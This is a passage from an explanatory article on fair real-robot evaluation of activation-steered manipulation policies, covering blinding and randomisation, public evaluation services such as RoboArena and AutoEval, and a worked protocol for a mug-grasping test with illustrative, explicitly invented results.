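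When steering raises success for no obvious reason, it helps to look at what the robot did. Recording video of every RoboTwin rollout increased the time per rollout from 86 to 160 seconds, so Chen and colleagues instead plotted the paths of the gripper and objects, along with the area the program accepts. They watched videos only where a plot looked suspicious.

### Drift, resets and people who know too much

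On a physical robot, conditions change from one rollout to the next. The light changes, a camera shifts slightly, and the gripper's pads wear down. *RoboArena* (2025) lists scene layouts, lighting and manufacturing differences between robots among the conditions that are hard to keep equal. Operators and scorers can also bias the comparison. An operator who knows that the next rollout is steered may turn a mug's handle towards the arm without meaning to. A scorer who expects steering to work may count the rollout as a success when the mug ends up half on its coaster.

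Three precautions deal with most of this:

- **Interleaving** means running the steered and unsteered policies close together in time, so that slow changes affect both.
- **Randomising** means letting a program choose which goes first. If the steered policy always went second, it would always get the scene after an extra reset.
- **Blinding** means hiding from the operator and the scorer which policy is running. The operator should also finish setting up the scene before the program chooses.

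Blinding the scorer is harder with steering than in most comparisons, because the robot's behaviour can reveal which policy is running. If the user asked for a low path and the arm stays close to the table, the scorer can guess that the policy was steered. One solution is to have one person judge whether the task is complete from only the end of each video, while sensors or a second person check the constraint.

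RoboArena uses all of these ideas on a large scale. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), seven academic institutions took part, each with the DROID platform. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, then ran two anonymous policies one after the other in the same scene. The ranking from 612 such comparisons agreed better with exhaustive testing than a conventional single-site evaluation did. Other developers now use RoboArena as a reference. NVIDIA reports that rankings in its simulated benchmark RoboLab correlate strongly with RoboArena's Elo scores, ratings calculated from wins and losses.

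A laboratory could enter a steered policy and its unsteered version as separate policies. However, an Elo score doesn't show whether steering lowers performance by 3 or 10 percentage points, and evaluators who choose their own tasks will rarely choose ones where the constraint matters. *RoboColosseum* notes that this freedom makes it difficult to study one factor at a time. For steering, it is better to keep the anonymous paired comparisons but use a fixed set of tasks.

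*AutoEval* automates most of the evaluation process. A trained classifier decides whether each rollout succeeded, and a separate policy resets the scene. Its developers opened two public stations with WidowX arms, which are small and fairly cheap, and offered four tasks with a drawer or a sink until January 2026. armnet, another public service, doesn't need a classifier because its two-armed robot presses buttons on a box that registers the presses. The buttons spring back by themselves. Each test has only 20 rollouts.

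Automatic scoring avoids the influence of a human scorer's expectations, but it can still be biased. Suppose a classifier trained on ordinary rollouts misses 2% of the unsteered policy's successes. If steering makes the robot hold objects in an unusual way, the classifier might miss 10% of the steered policy's successes. If both policies had a true success rate of 90%, the measured rates would be 88% and 81%, and steering would appear to lower the success rate. Having people check a random sample of rollouts from each policy would reveal the error.

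*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes plans for RoboColosseum, a newer and larger project with more than 100 robots in 140 environments and 10,000 hours of evaluation. At three minutes per rollout, that would be about 200,000 rollouts. Its Open Track will compare policies in pairs, as RoboArena does, and can give more trials to pairs whose order is still uncertain. The partners, who include the AI company Hugging Face, also plan to publish every rollout, even failures, which would make it hard to report only the successful runs.

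### A worked protocol

Suppose a laboratory wants to test an observer that steers a DROID arm towards a mug's handle. The numbers below are invented, but a small team could run the test in about a week.

The robot has to lift the mug and put it upright on a coaster within 60 seconds. The constraint is that it lifts the mug by the handle, with no finger inside. The team decides that steering may lower task success by at most 10 percentage points. If the unsteered policy succeeds about 90% of the time, testing this takes roughly 111 rollouts per method, so the team plans 120. It writes all this down, with the scoring rules and the calculation it will use, before the first test rollout.

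To develop the methods, the team records 60 unsteered rollouts, labels the grasps and fits the observer. It then allots 40 rollouts to tuning the observer and 40 to choosing the best of eight prompts. The mugs and positions differ from those in the test. The team changes no settings after this stage.

**Choosing what to compare.** There are four conditions, all with the same checkpoint, time limit, number of actions per call and activation-editing software:

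- the original policy, with an edit of zero
- the best prompt, also with an edit of zero
- the observer
- a random edit, for which the observer calculates the size of each edit and the software applies it in an unrelated direction

The team prepares twenty random directions and uses each for six rollouts, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky direction. Before the test, it replays recorded observations with fixed noise to confirm that an edit of zero leaves the actions unchanged.

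A program draws 120 positions and handle angles for the mug. For each one, the operator matches the scene to an overlay on the camera image and confirms that it is ready. The program puts the four conditions in random order only after this confirmation. The operator sees them labeled "attempt 1" to "attempt 4" and restores the scene before each. If the operator has to press the emergency stop, the attempt counts as a failure. If a camera disconnects, the team repeats all four attempts and keeps the originals in its records. The 480 rollouts take about 24 hours at three minutes each.

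One person judges task success from the last few seconds of each video, and another judges the grasp from a clip of the lift. Both see the clips in random order without knowing which condition each came from. A third person rescores a fifth of the clips to measure how often scorers disagree.

**Analysing the results.** The team counts all four combinations of success and grasp:

| Condition | Success, by handle | Success, otherwise | Failure, by handle | Failure, otherwise |
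|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 15 | 93 | 2 | 10 |
| Best prompt | 50 | 56 | 6 | 8 |
| Random edit | 16 | 91 | 2 | 11 |
| Observer | 82 | 22 | 9 | 7 |

The observer raises the joint success rate from 13% to 68%, compared with 42% for the best prompt. The random edit changes almost nothing, so the direction of the observer's edit evidently matters.

Task success falls from 108 to 104 of 120, or by 3.3 points. Suppose only the original policy succeeds from 12 of the starting positions, and only the steered one from 8. The lower bound for paired trials is then

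L = (8 − 12)/120 − 1.645 · √(20 − 16/120) / 120 = −0.094

The loss is therefore smaller than 9.4 points at 95% confidence, so steering passes with the 10-point margin but would have failed with a 5-point margin.

The team publishes one row of data for each rollout, listing the condition, mug position, attempt order, random seed, finishing time and both scores, along with the video. It includes the interrupted attempts and the 140 development rollouts, and lists every layer, strength and prompt it tried and rejected. Other researchers can then apply a stricter definition of success or a different time limit without repeating the experiment.
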